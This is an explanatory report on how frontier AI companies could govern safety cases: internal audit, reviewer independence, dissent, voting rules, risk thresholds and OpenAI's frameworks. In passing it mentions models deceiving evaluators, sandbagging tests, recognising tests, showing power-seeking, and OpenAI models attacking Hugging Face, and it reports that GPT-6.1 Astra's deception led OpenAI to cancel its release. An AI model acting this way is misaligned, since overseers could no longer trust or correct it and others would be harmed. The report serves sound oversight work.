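Many large companies already divide risk management among people who are more or less directly involved in the work. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could adopt the most popular version of this arrangement, the Three Lines Model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also co-wrote the paper by Buhl and colleagues, which suggests using the model for safety cases.

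The first line provides the company's products and manages the risks they create. The second line helps the first with risk management, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well the first two are doing. A frontier developer could fit the people involved in a safety case into the model like this:

| Place in the model | People | Part in the safety case | Whom they report to |
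|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Research and product teams, including the authors | Write the case and manage the risks | The executives in charge of research and products |
| Second line | Safety reviewers and risk specialists | Advise the authors and challenge the case | A chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third line | Internal auditors | Check whether the writing and the reviewing can be trusted | The board, usually through its audit committee |
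| Governing body | The board of directors | Oversees the executives, using reports from all three lines | Shareholders and other stakeholders |

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) places an AI company's development, risk management and internal audit departments in the same three lines. It says the audit committee should examine whether the lines work in practice.

Which line somebody belongs to depends on the work they do, whatever their department is called. A dedicated safety case team might sit in the risk department, but if it writes the case, somebody else has to challenge it. The second line's duties can also conflict, because a safety reviewer who helped to design an evaluation is badly placed to call it worthless later.

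The first two lines are both part of management. However sceptical the safety reviewers are, they and the developers ultimately work for the same chief executive. Only the auditors are organisationally independent of the executives who want to launch the model.

### What internal auditors could do

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors would give the board a second source of information. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

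Auditors therefore don't need to repeat the safety reviewers' work. Schuett suggests that they examine how the company chose its evaluations and find out which ones other developers run. They could use early results to predict later ones, to help show how well the evaluations generalise. They could also sit in on discussions of results, since the people who build a model often run its tests during training and have reasons to play down bad news. Auditors with enough technical skill might test for themselves whether the model can deceive its evaluators.

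He also wants auditors to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. If a framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, the staff involved have a strong incentive to find them adequate, because a pause is so expensive. Auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the assessment was genuine. For a safety case, they could trace what happened to a few of the reviewers' objections. If an objection is marked "resolved", somebody should be able to explain what changed.

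Going by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote his 2022 article. He said that the big technology companies, including Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, did appear to have one. But internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, so a parent company's auditors may never look at a model evaluation.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions such as how much technical information the auditors should see and how often they should audit. It also considers how to staff the function, since outsiders may be more independent but can make secrets harder to protect. The frequency of audits matters a good deal for frontier AI because a company could replace a model between annual audits.

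### Objections to the model

The Three Lines Model is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, although this figure excludes those who had never heard of it. Schuett cites somewhat better research on internal audit alone. In one study, based on a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The audits may have reduced risk, or they may just have reassured the managers.

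Critics also say that the first line may be rewarded more for profit than for caution, and that the second may be too close to the first or lack the skills to challenge it. Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model, write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Extra lines can also make everyone feel safer than they should, and they cost money and slow the company down.

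For AI companies, the most serious problem may be that the second line could see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this. If the auditors then rely on the second line's summary, all three lines are working from the same selection of evidence. Three reviewers who each independently miss a flaw 30% of the time would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, but they would always miss a flaw that was absent from what the first line handed over.

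Schuett concedes that internal audit has limits. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them. Very few people know both auditing and frontier AI, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks that if auditors had found flaws in its risk assessment, repeating the work could have added weeks or months.

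He regards these as problems to manage, not reasons to do without auditors. That seems right, as long as companies don't expect too much of them. Auditors who aren't experts in biology can't do the biology reviewer's job, but they can still discover that she had two days, saw only a summary and has never persuaded anyone to change anything.

### Checking whether reviewers are independent

It is useful to divide independence into parts that an auditor or board member can check, because the word "independent" is vague and a company can use it for any team listed separately on its organisation chart.

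| Part of independence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who can overrule, reassign or dismiss the lead reviewer, and whether she can go to the board without that person's permission |
| Pay and promotion | Who appraises the reviewers, and whether any of their pay depends on the launch |
| Access | Whether they can run the model and read the raw logs themselves, including those from abandoned tests |
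| Time | How many working days they had with the final safety case before the planned launch |
| Dissent | Whether their objections reach the decision-makers unedited, and what they may publish |
| Protection from retaliation | What happened to the last few people who objected |

A team can pass some of these tests and fail others. Reviewers who report directly to the board have little chance of finding what the authors left out if they see only the authors' slides. If reviewers have full access but report to the head of product, they may find a flaw and have it dismissed as out of scope. The results can also change, for example when a company reorganises its safety teams, as OpenAI has done, so somebody should check again each time.

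Pay is the hardest source of bias for a company to remove from inside. The company can stop tying reviewers' bonuses to launch dates and have someone outside the product teams decide on their promotions, but reviewers who own shares in the company still gain from its success. This is one reason to have some outside reviewers as well.

Schuett expects that commercial pressure to release models quickly may lead developers to rush their auditors, and safety reviewers face the same pressure. It is easy to check how many days the schedule allows for review. It also helps to ask whether a reviewer's objection has ever delayed a launch, because such a delay is better evidence of independence than any policy document. If no objection has ever delayed a launch, either every safety case was sound or the reviewers have little influence, and a board should want to know which.

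A right to dissent has an internal part and a public part. Internally, it means that decision-makers see the objection in the reviewer's own words. A company could ask someone other than the authors to write a dissent report arguing against their conclusion, and require the authors to reply to it. Publishing an objection is harder, because one about biological weapons might explain how to get around a safeguard. The company could disclose that there was a disagreement, publish a summary, and let someone other than the authors decide what to remove, so that the people being criticized can't withhold embarrassing points by calling them security risks.

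Protection from retaliation matters most when the other arrangements have failed. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead or to senior management. She could also tell the auditors things that would be dangerous to make public, because they work inside the company. They could take the matter to the board and advise her on how to protect herself. Internal auditors don't usually do this, and it would work only if staff trusted them before any crisis.

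### Assigned and sincere dissent

A company that worries about too much agreement can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the proposal. Research generally finds that this works better than having no challenge at all. De Dreu and Weingart report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, by Valacich and Schwenk, says past research found that groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. In *Experiential effects of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner studied middle managers working on strategic plans. Groups with a devil's advocate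 made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and every participant started with a low figure, below $150,000. The arguments participants saw on screen were scripted. In some groups, everyone seemed to agree. In others, one member argued for a high figure, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

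Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), asked participants for as many solutions as they could think of to a management problem. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who was known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one who was known to believe it. Again, all the dissenters followed the same script. Participants came up with more and better solutions only when they faced the sincere dissenter. Even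 the devil's advocate who was known to believe her own arguments did not have this effect, because somebody had told her to make them.

That result is awkward for a company that plans to appoint a sceptic as its official critic. But the setting was contrived, and the participants were generating ideas, not looking for a mistake in a technical argument.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment closer to working life, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence explained part of this effect, which suggests that split groups look harder because they are less sure of themselves.

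Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option when they started out divided and also used a devil's advocate. A company that has already spent heavily on training a model faces a similar temptation to keep going.

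None of these experiments tested expert safety reviewers, who, unlike the scripted dissenters, can gather new evidence. If a reviewer produces a jailbreak that works, it hardly matters whether she was sincere when she started looking. Sincerity should matter more for questions of judgement, such as whether a model failed a test on purpose, where the safety case's writers can always find a reason to dismiss an objection that nobody seems to believe.

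Evidence from other experts and from senior managers is mixed. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about the task and team performance. The benefits are clearer when the disagreement doesn't turn personal and when researchers measure the quality of a particular decision, and both conditions could hold in a well-run safety review. The article also reports that when somebody prompted doctors to weigh alternatives, they were more accurate in diagnosing cases that invite biased thinking. But Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school, describes research that links strategic disagreement among senior managers to worse decisions and weaker company performance, partly because relationships broke down. Managers at struggling companies may also have more to disagree about, so the weak performance could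 have led to the disagreement.

A company can use these findings without waiting for an experiment on AI reviewers. Before any discussion, it could ask each reviewer to write down privately whether they would approve the safety case and what worries them most. Any reviewer who would not approve it could then write a dissent in their own name, and the company could give them the time and access to test it. If every reviewer would approve, the company can still assign someone to search for flaws, but it should let that person reach their own conclusion.

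## Who should decide, and by what rule?

After the reviewers have recorded their objections, somebody with authority over the model has to decide whether it goes ahead. In a hurried meeting, that person can easily merge three judgements: whether the safety case's argument is sound, whether the residual risk (the risk left after the planned safeguards) is acceptable, and whether the benefits justify going ahead. An executive who says that the biology tests are a bit thin, but a competitor is launching next week, is using a fact about the market to judge the strength of the evidence, which the launch does not affect.

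### Who can make each judgement

| Judgement | What it depends on | Who could properly make it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument sound? | Evidence and logic | Expert reviewers with no stake in the launch |
| Is the residual risk acceptable? | How much danger other people should have to bear | A regulator or, where none has set a limit, the board |
| Do the benefits justify the step? | What the release would achieve, compared with waiting or releasing to fewer people | The chief executive, once the argument is sound and the risk acceptable |

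Expertise doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. A biologist may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but she has no special right to accept that danger on the public's behalf. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators should ideally set the limit, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on society. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, similarly want society to decide how far the most powerful future AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

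The chief executive is better placed to judge the benefits, though she also gains from the launch. It helps to ask her how much benefit releasing now would add over the alternative, rather than how much benefit the model will bring in total. If the alternative is to release the same model four weeks later, the added benefit is four weeks of use.

These judgements also have to be made in order. If the argument is unsound, nobody knows how large the residual risk is or can sensibly accept it. If the risk is above the limit, the benefits can't justify accepting it. Koessler and colleagues say that benefits should always count in setting a limit. The common guidance to ignore benefits above the limit seems to be about applying it.

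### Advice, a required pass, vetoes or a board

In the simplest design, reviewers advise the chief executive, who decides. This is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. But one person makes all three judgements at once, usually with a launch date in mind, and can reject the advice without telling anybody.

Buhl and colleagues recommend a stronger rule for future generations of models, under which a developer should commit to not deploying a model until its safety case has passed internal review. Leadership would still decide whether to launch, but it couldn't launch a model whose case had failed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

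Requiring reviewers' approval works only if the reviewers know what they are approving. If the company simply asks them whether the model can go ahead, they may end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. They may also accept weaker evidence because they think the model would be useful.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, and for each to be able to veto the run. They include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The senior managers in charge of the run also answer for the safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to care about the argument. But a research vice-president who is responsible for a run is unlikely to stop it, so the vetoes held by the head of safety and the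 chief scientist probably matter more.

A board committee with power to reverse the decision is less involved in the launch, but it may hear about the decision late. It can still withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall published weights or undo an attack that a user has already carried out. The company therefore has to tell the committee before the decision takes effect, early enough for it to object.

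The exact wording of a committee's powers matters. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an advisory group and overseen by a board committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), written by critics of the company's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, which includes halting releases. Under a right of approval, a release must wait until the committee acts, whereas under oversight it may go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

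A company can combine these designs. It could require the reviewers' approval but have them judge only whether the argument is sound. The board could set the acceptable level of risk before anyone has seen the model's results, and the chief executive could then decide whether the benefits justify a release within that limit. A board committee could have a week to reverse her decision. This process is slower than one in which reviewers only advise, but it prevents any one person from making all three judgements.

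### What a voting rule does to mistakes

If several people judge whether the argument is sound, the company also needs a rule for combining their answers. Imagine three people who each miss a flawed safety case 30% of the time and reject a sound one 10% of the time. If any one of them may veto, a flawed case passes only when all three miss the flaw, but a sound case also needs all three to accept it:

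P(flawed case passes) = 0.3³ = 0.027

P(sound case blocked) = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Under majority rule, two people's mistakes are enough to pass a flawed case, but it also takes two to block a sound one:

P(flawed case passes) = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

P(sound case blocked) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Rule | Flawed cases that pass | Sound cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 30% | 10% |
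| Three people, any one may veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three people, majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Five people, four must approve | 3.1% | 8.1% |

The choice between a veto and a majority depends on how common flawed cases are and how much each mistake costs. Let q be the share of cases that are flawed, L the loss from passing a flawed one and D the loss from blocking a sound one. The veto is better when

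0.189 × q × L > 0.243 × (1 − q) × D.

If one case in ten is flawed, the veto is better as long as passing a flawed case is at least 12 times as bad as blocking a sound one. That is plausible for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but hard to believe for an update that changes a chatbot's tone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence under the authority of the US Congress, also matches the voting rule to the stakes. The project's board would need a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions and a supermajority for more consequential, possibly irreversible ones.

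The supermajority of four out of five looks particularly good because it stops nearly as many flawed cases as the three-person veto and blocks fewer than a third as many sound ones. It requires two more capable people, who must be as independent as the first three.

If one case in ten is flawed, the three-person veto blocks about 34% of all cases, and 71% of the blocked cases are sound. Executives would learn that most vetoes are mistaken, and they would look for ways around them. Whoever casts a veto should therefore have to name the claim they doubt and say what would change their mind, so that the people who wrote a sound case can fix the problem quickly.

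All of this assumes that everyone has the same error rates, which are invented, and that the decision-makers' errors are independent. In practice, they often read the same documents and miss the same problems. It also assumes that each case is either flawed or sound and that the only answers are yes and no, but a model with a flawed safety case may be harmless, and a good decision is often a yes with conditions.

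The example also assumes that people behave the same way under every rule. Someone who knows that two colleagues can also veto may read less carefully, and launch pressure may affect all three. If pressure doubles each person's chance of missing a flaw to 60%, then 21.6% of flawed cases (0.6³) pass under the veto rule, the same share that passed under majority rule without the pressure.

It also leaves out repeated attempts. If a team submits the same flawed case ten times, and the three people judge it afresh each time, the case has about a 24% chance of getting past the veto at least once. A company should therefore refuse to reconsider a case unless it has changed, and should tell the decision-makers how many times it has failed.

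The low figures also depend on everyone answering the same question. If the head of safety examines the evidence while the chief scientist considers scientific value and the head of research the schedule, three people can veto but only one is looking for flaws, so the chance of missing a flaw is 30% again.

A company could measure its decision-makers' error rates by giving them practice cases with planted flaws. Twenty cases would give only a rough estimate, since someone who misses the flaws in six could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. But a board would still learn more from that estimate than from an assurance that its reviewers are rigorous.

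### Deadlocks and overrides

When decision-makers can't agree on a new step, the model should stay at its current stage, because the people who wrote the safety case carry the burden of proof. Disagreements about something already under way are harder to handle. If two executives argue for a week about whether to stop a training run, the run continues for that week, so the delay favors the one who wanted to continue.

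*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes making training easier to stop than to restart. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger an initial halt through a single contact person, whose job would be to carry it out. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case for continuing, including plans for emergencies after internal deployment. A company could adopt most of this without new legislation. It would have to tolerate some false alarms, which is acceptable if the first halt lasts only a few hours.

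Some halts should happen without waiting for a person to decide. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set specific blocking thresholds for that recognition, according to The Indian Express. Rules like these prevent work from continuing just because the person on call is asleep.

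A veto that the chief executive can overrule alone is only advice. One solution is to let only the board overrule a veto, and only by a supermajority. The board would have to do so in writing before the step takes effect, with the objection attached in the objector's own words. Even the board shouldn't be able to vote that an unsound argument is sound. If the chief executive thinks the reviewers are wrong about the evidence, she could ask for one fresh review by different people. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators consider an appeals process for their own decisions on safety cases, and the fresh review would be the equivalent inside a company.

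### Launch deadlines

A launch date can determine the decision before anyone has read the safety case. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, warning that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a fuller version of the same report, adds that executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

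No one can say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But according to the employees, a question about risk was decided on the basis of the schedule, and email was the strongest means they had of objecting.

A company can protect review time by tying the launch date to it. For example, the rule might require ten working days between freezing the safety case and making the decision. If the writers finish four days late, the launch automatically moves back four days, and the reviewers don't have to ask for more time. Executives could still shorten the review, but they would have to do so openly and in their own names.

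### Who approves the small changes?

A board can't approve every repair to a filter, so the company can let a named manager approve changes that the current safety case already covers and send everything else through the full process. As in the nuclear industry, the potential hazard should determine which route a change takes. Changes that only tighten a safeguard should take the fastest route, since a delay would leave users exposed to the weakness being fixed.

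Small changes add up, however. The 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for additional training using up to 10% of the pre-training computation. Six updates of 2% each would exceed that, although each would look like a minor release on its own. The manager therefore has to add up the changes since the last full review, and must lose the power to approve more when the total reaches the limit.

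The company also has to know who really decides. Employees told the reporters that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. That isn't wrong in itself, but a rule that gives a decision to the chief executive won't work if someone else is making it.

### Can a chief executive or a board follow the argument?

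Anthropic has noted that a full safety case for a frontier model could run to hundreds of pages, like those in older industries. At three minutes a page, 300 pages would take 15 hours to read, and a director who isn't an AI researcher still would not understand all of it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts who can assess safety cases thoroughly. A company would find this harder because its board also has to oversee finance, legal matters and the chief executive's performance. It could appoint two or three technical directors, but the other members might defer to them. Many people with the right expertise have also worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one.

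Separating the judgements makes the problem more manageable, because directors who are deciding whether a risk is acceptable don't have to check the statistics behind every test. They need to know which claims the argument depends on most, how the reviewers think those claims could fail, and who would be hurt if they did. The safety case's writers can explain the argument in ten pages, but the reviewers should describe their own doubts.

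Before the directors vote, someone outside the project could ask each of them to explain the safety case's weakest important claim without notes. If most of them can't, the company should postpone the decision.

### Fixed limits or judgement?

The board or a regulator could state the acceptable risk as a number. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

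Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for explicit risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly addresses harm to society, for which a capability threshold is only a proxy. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to look at its results and decide that whatever risk they show is acceptable. If the thresholds for different dangers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, the company can see whether it is devoting too many resources to one and too few to another. A threshold also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so that staff don't calculate a risk that nobody acts on. And it leaves developers free to find better safeguards.

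The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives people a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to push the total estimate towards the result they want.

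A company with a reliable risk estimate would still have to choose a limit, and it can't determine the right one by testing the model. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators consider a yearly probability of 10^-6 acceptable when companies transport dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators consider 10^-9 unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The limit of 10^-7 in the 2024 sketch would therefore satisfy the British rule but be 100 times the level that Swiss regulators consider unacceptable.

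Whoever sets a risk limit also has to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or to the average over all possibilities, because even a small chance that the safety argument is wrong can outweigh a very low estimate. They also have to specify whether the limit covers one model or all of them, because ten models that each carry a risk just under 10^-7 together carry a risk of nearly 10^-6.

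When a company estimates a model's risk, it often makes sense to count only the risk that the model adds to what already exists. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the systems they expect from competitors in that baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Judgement lets a decision-maker consider things that the calculation leaves out, such as a new kind of attack or how easily a release could be reversed. But she can also use that freedom to excuse a launch that she wants. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company may sometimes keep a capability threshold even when its risk estimates suggest that the threshold is too lax, because the capabilities are very beneficial or the estimates are unreliable. If the executives who want to launch can invoke that exception themselves, the threshold will not restrain them much.

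For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto a decision to proceed or be required to approve it.

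A risk estimate that nobody fully trusts seems best used to determine who decides whether to launch. When the estimate is above the limit, the decision should pass to people who have less to gain from the launch, though they may conclude that the estimate is wrong. An estimate below the limit shouldn't entitle the company to release the model, since the estimate may be too low.

It also matters who measures a model's capabilities. OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a shared capability limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.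 The values that OpenAI has published are based on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If society chose a limit on that basis, it would have to take the developer's word for whether a model had passed the limit.

### A decision record

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they have defined how they make go/no-go decisions. One framework gets half marks because it has clear tables for assessing risk but doesn't fully explain the basis for decisions or say who makes them. It gets no marks on risk owners because it doesn't mention any.

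A decision record can fill these gaps for each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment protocols as covering whether, how and under what conditions a company releases a system, so the record needs more than a signed approval. The example below is for an invented model, Model K, which has a filter against requests for help with biological weapons.

| Entry | Record for Model K |
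|---|---|
| Decision | Release to anyone with an account, in two stages |
| Claim relied on | With the filter on, the model adds less risk of a biological attack than the limit the board set before testing; this depends on the filter missing at most 1% of harmful requests |
| Open doubts | Nobody has tested requests that mix languages; the model may have recognised two of the nine capability tests |
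| Dissent | One reviewer says the filter's builders wrote the test requests, and real attackers will be more inventive |
| Authors' reply | Outsiders wrote 500 new requests, and 4 got through; the reviewer replies that 500 is too few |
| Vote | Four of five reviewers find the argument sound for the first stage; four were needed |
| Risk and benefits | The board committee accepts the residual risk; the chief executive judges that early access for researchers justifies the first stage |
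| Conditions | 10,000 verified users at first; no connection to laboratory equipment; a larger filter test and a new vote before the second stage |
| Risk owner | The head of safeguards, by name, who can switch the model off without asking anyone |
| Expiry | Six months after release, or earlier if further training uses up the buffer |
| Events that force a halt | 20 or more successes in a monthly check of 1,000 harmful requests; a public jailbreak that the filter can't stop within a day; a high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges within 30 minutes |

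The dissenting reviewer's objection in this example is reasonable, because the test doesn't establish the claim. Four successes in 500 requests is a rate of 0.8%, but the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.8%, which is above the 1% in the claim. The decision-makers acted on her objection without cancelling the release. They limited the first stage to users whose identity the company had checked, and required better evidence before the second.

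The events that trigger a halt have to be ones staff can observe without debate, so an entry such as "a serious loss of confidence in the filter" would not qualify.

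## What procedures have frontier AI developers adopted?

The decision record for Model K names a dissenter, a risk owner and an expiry date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have written rules that settle only some of these points for real models. OpenAI has published the most detail, but it is spread across four documents, and the most demanding one applies only to reinforcement learning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in leading developers' safety policies. The companies still differ a good deal in which decisions require a safety case.

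### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company's later documents build on the April 2025 version. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

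Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write up their tests of a model in a capabilities report. If the model reaches High or Critical capability, they also write a safeguards report on whether the planned protections are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to leadership. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out that the group doesn't make the final decision. The framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone he designates, and that person accepts the residual risk and decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

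This is close to the simplest design in the last section, in which reviewers advise and one executive decides. The main addition is the board's power to step in. OpenAI's first framework already gave the board that power, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed this as rare among frontier developers. In the first framework, OpenAI also promised that qualified, independent outsiders would audit the evaluations, at intervals the advisory group would choose.

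The advisory group's independence depends on who sits on it and whom they work for. In spring 2025 its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI veteran, and its leaders rotated after one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025). A company spokesperson said the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation also means that a chair may soon work for an executive whose launch she opposed. By July 2026 OpenAI had merged safety and research under a vice-president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (2026) criticised this arrangement, which puts the second line inside the first in the terms of the Three Lines Model.

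The framework also has a gap that matters for safety cases. OpenAI set High and Critical thresholds in three "tracked" categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy in separate "research" categories, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. So a model that deceived its users but was no better at hacking or biology could pass through the framework without crossing a threshold. OpenAI did catch GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and cancel the model's release, but the thresholds were not designed to detect that kind of problem.

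OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

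### A second framework, for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law. The framework covers the company's released models and some internal use where the danger is that a model will get around oversight.

The newer framework also sets a lower threshold for serious harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

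OpenAI's procedure starts with tests that place a model in one of three tiers for most of the dangers it covers. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools may draw out more. It says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI won't release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it records why and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

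OpenAI doesn't call this document a safety case, but it gives a reason for accepting the remaining risk and states when the argument would no longer hold, two of the features that Barrett's team found missing from DeepMind's. A company that did both carefully would have most of what it needs to write a safety case. But the framework has no equivalent of a dissent report. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, a weaker promise than the audits it committed to in its first Preparedness Framework.

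OpenAI writes that the model "may be approved" if the residual risk is acceptable, but doesn't say there who approves it. The section on responsibilities assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo for California and OpenAI Ireland for the European Union. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. For more detail on who decides about deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, a separate document with a higher bar for severe harm. A lawyer could presumably reconcile the two documents, but an employee with an urgent objection would find that harder.

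OpenAI's rules on who can change the framework are clearer. The Safety Advisory Group, several named executives (including the heads of safety systems and preparedness) and the company's leadership can propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

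OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exemption depends on a release that may not happen. If OpenAI had skipped an update because it expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the old report would have stayed in place after the release was cancelled, while customers kept using the old model.

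### GPT-6 Astra under both frameworks

GPT-6 Astra reached the strictest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. This fits OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

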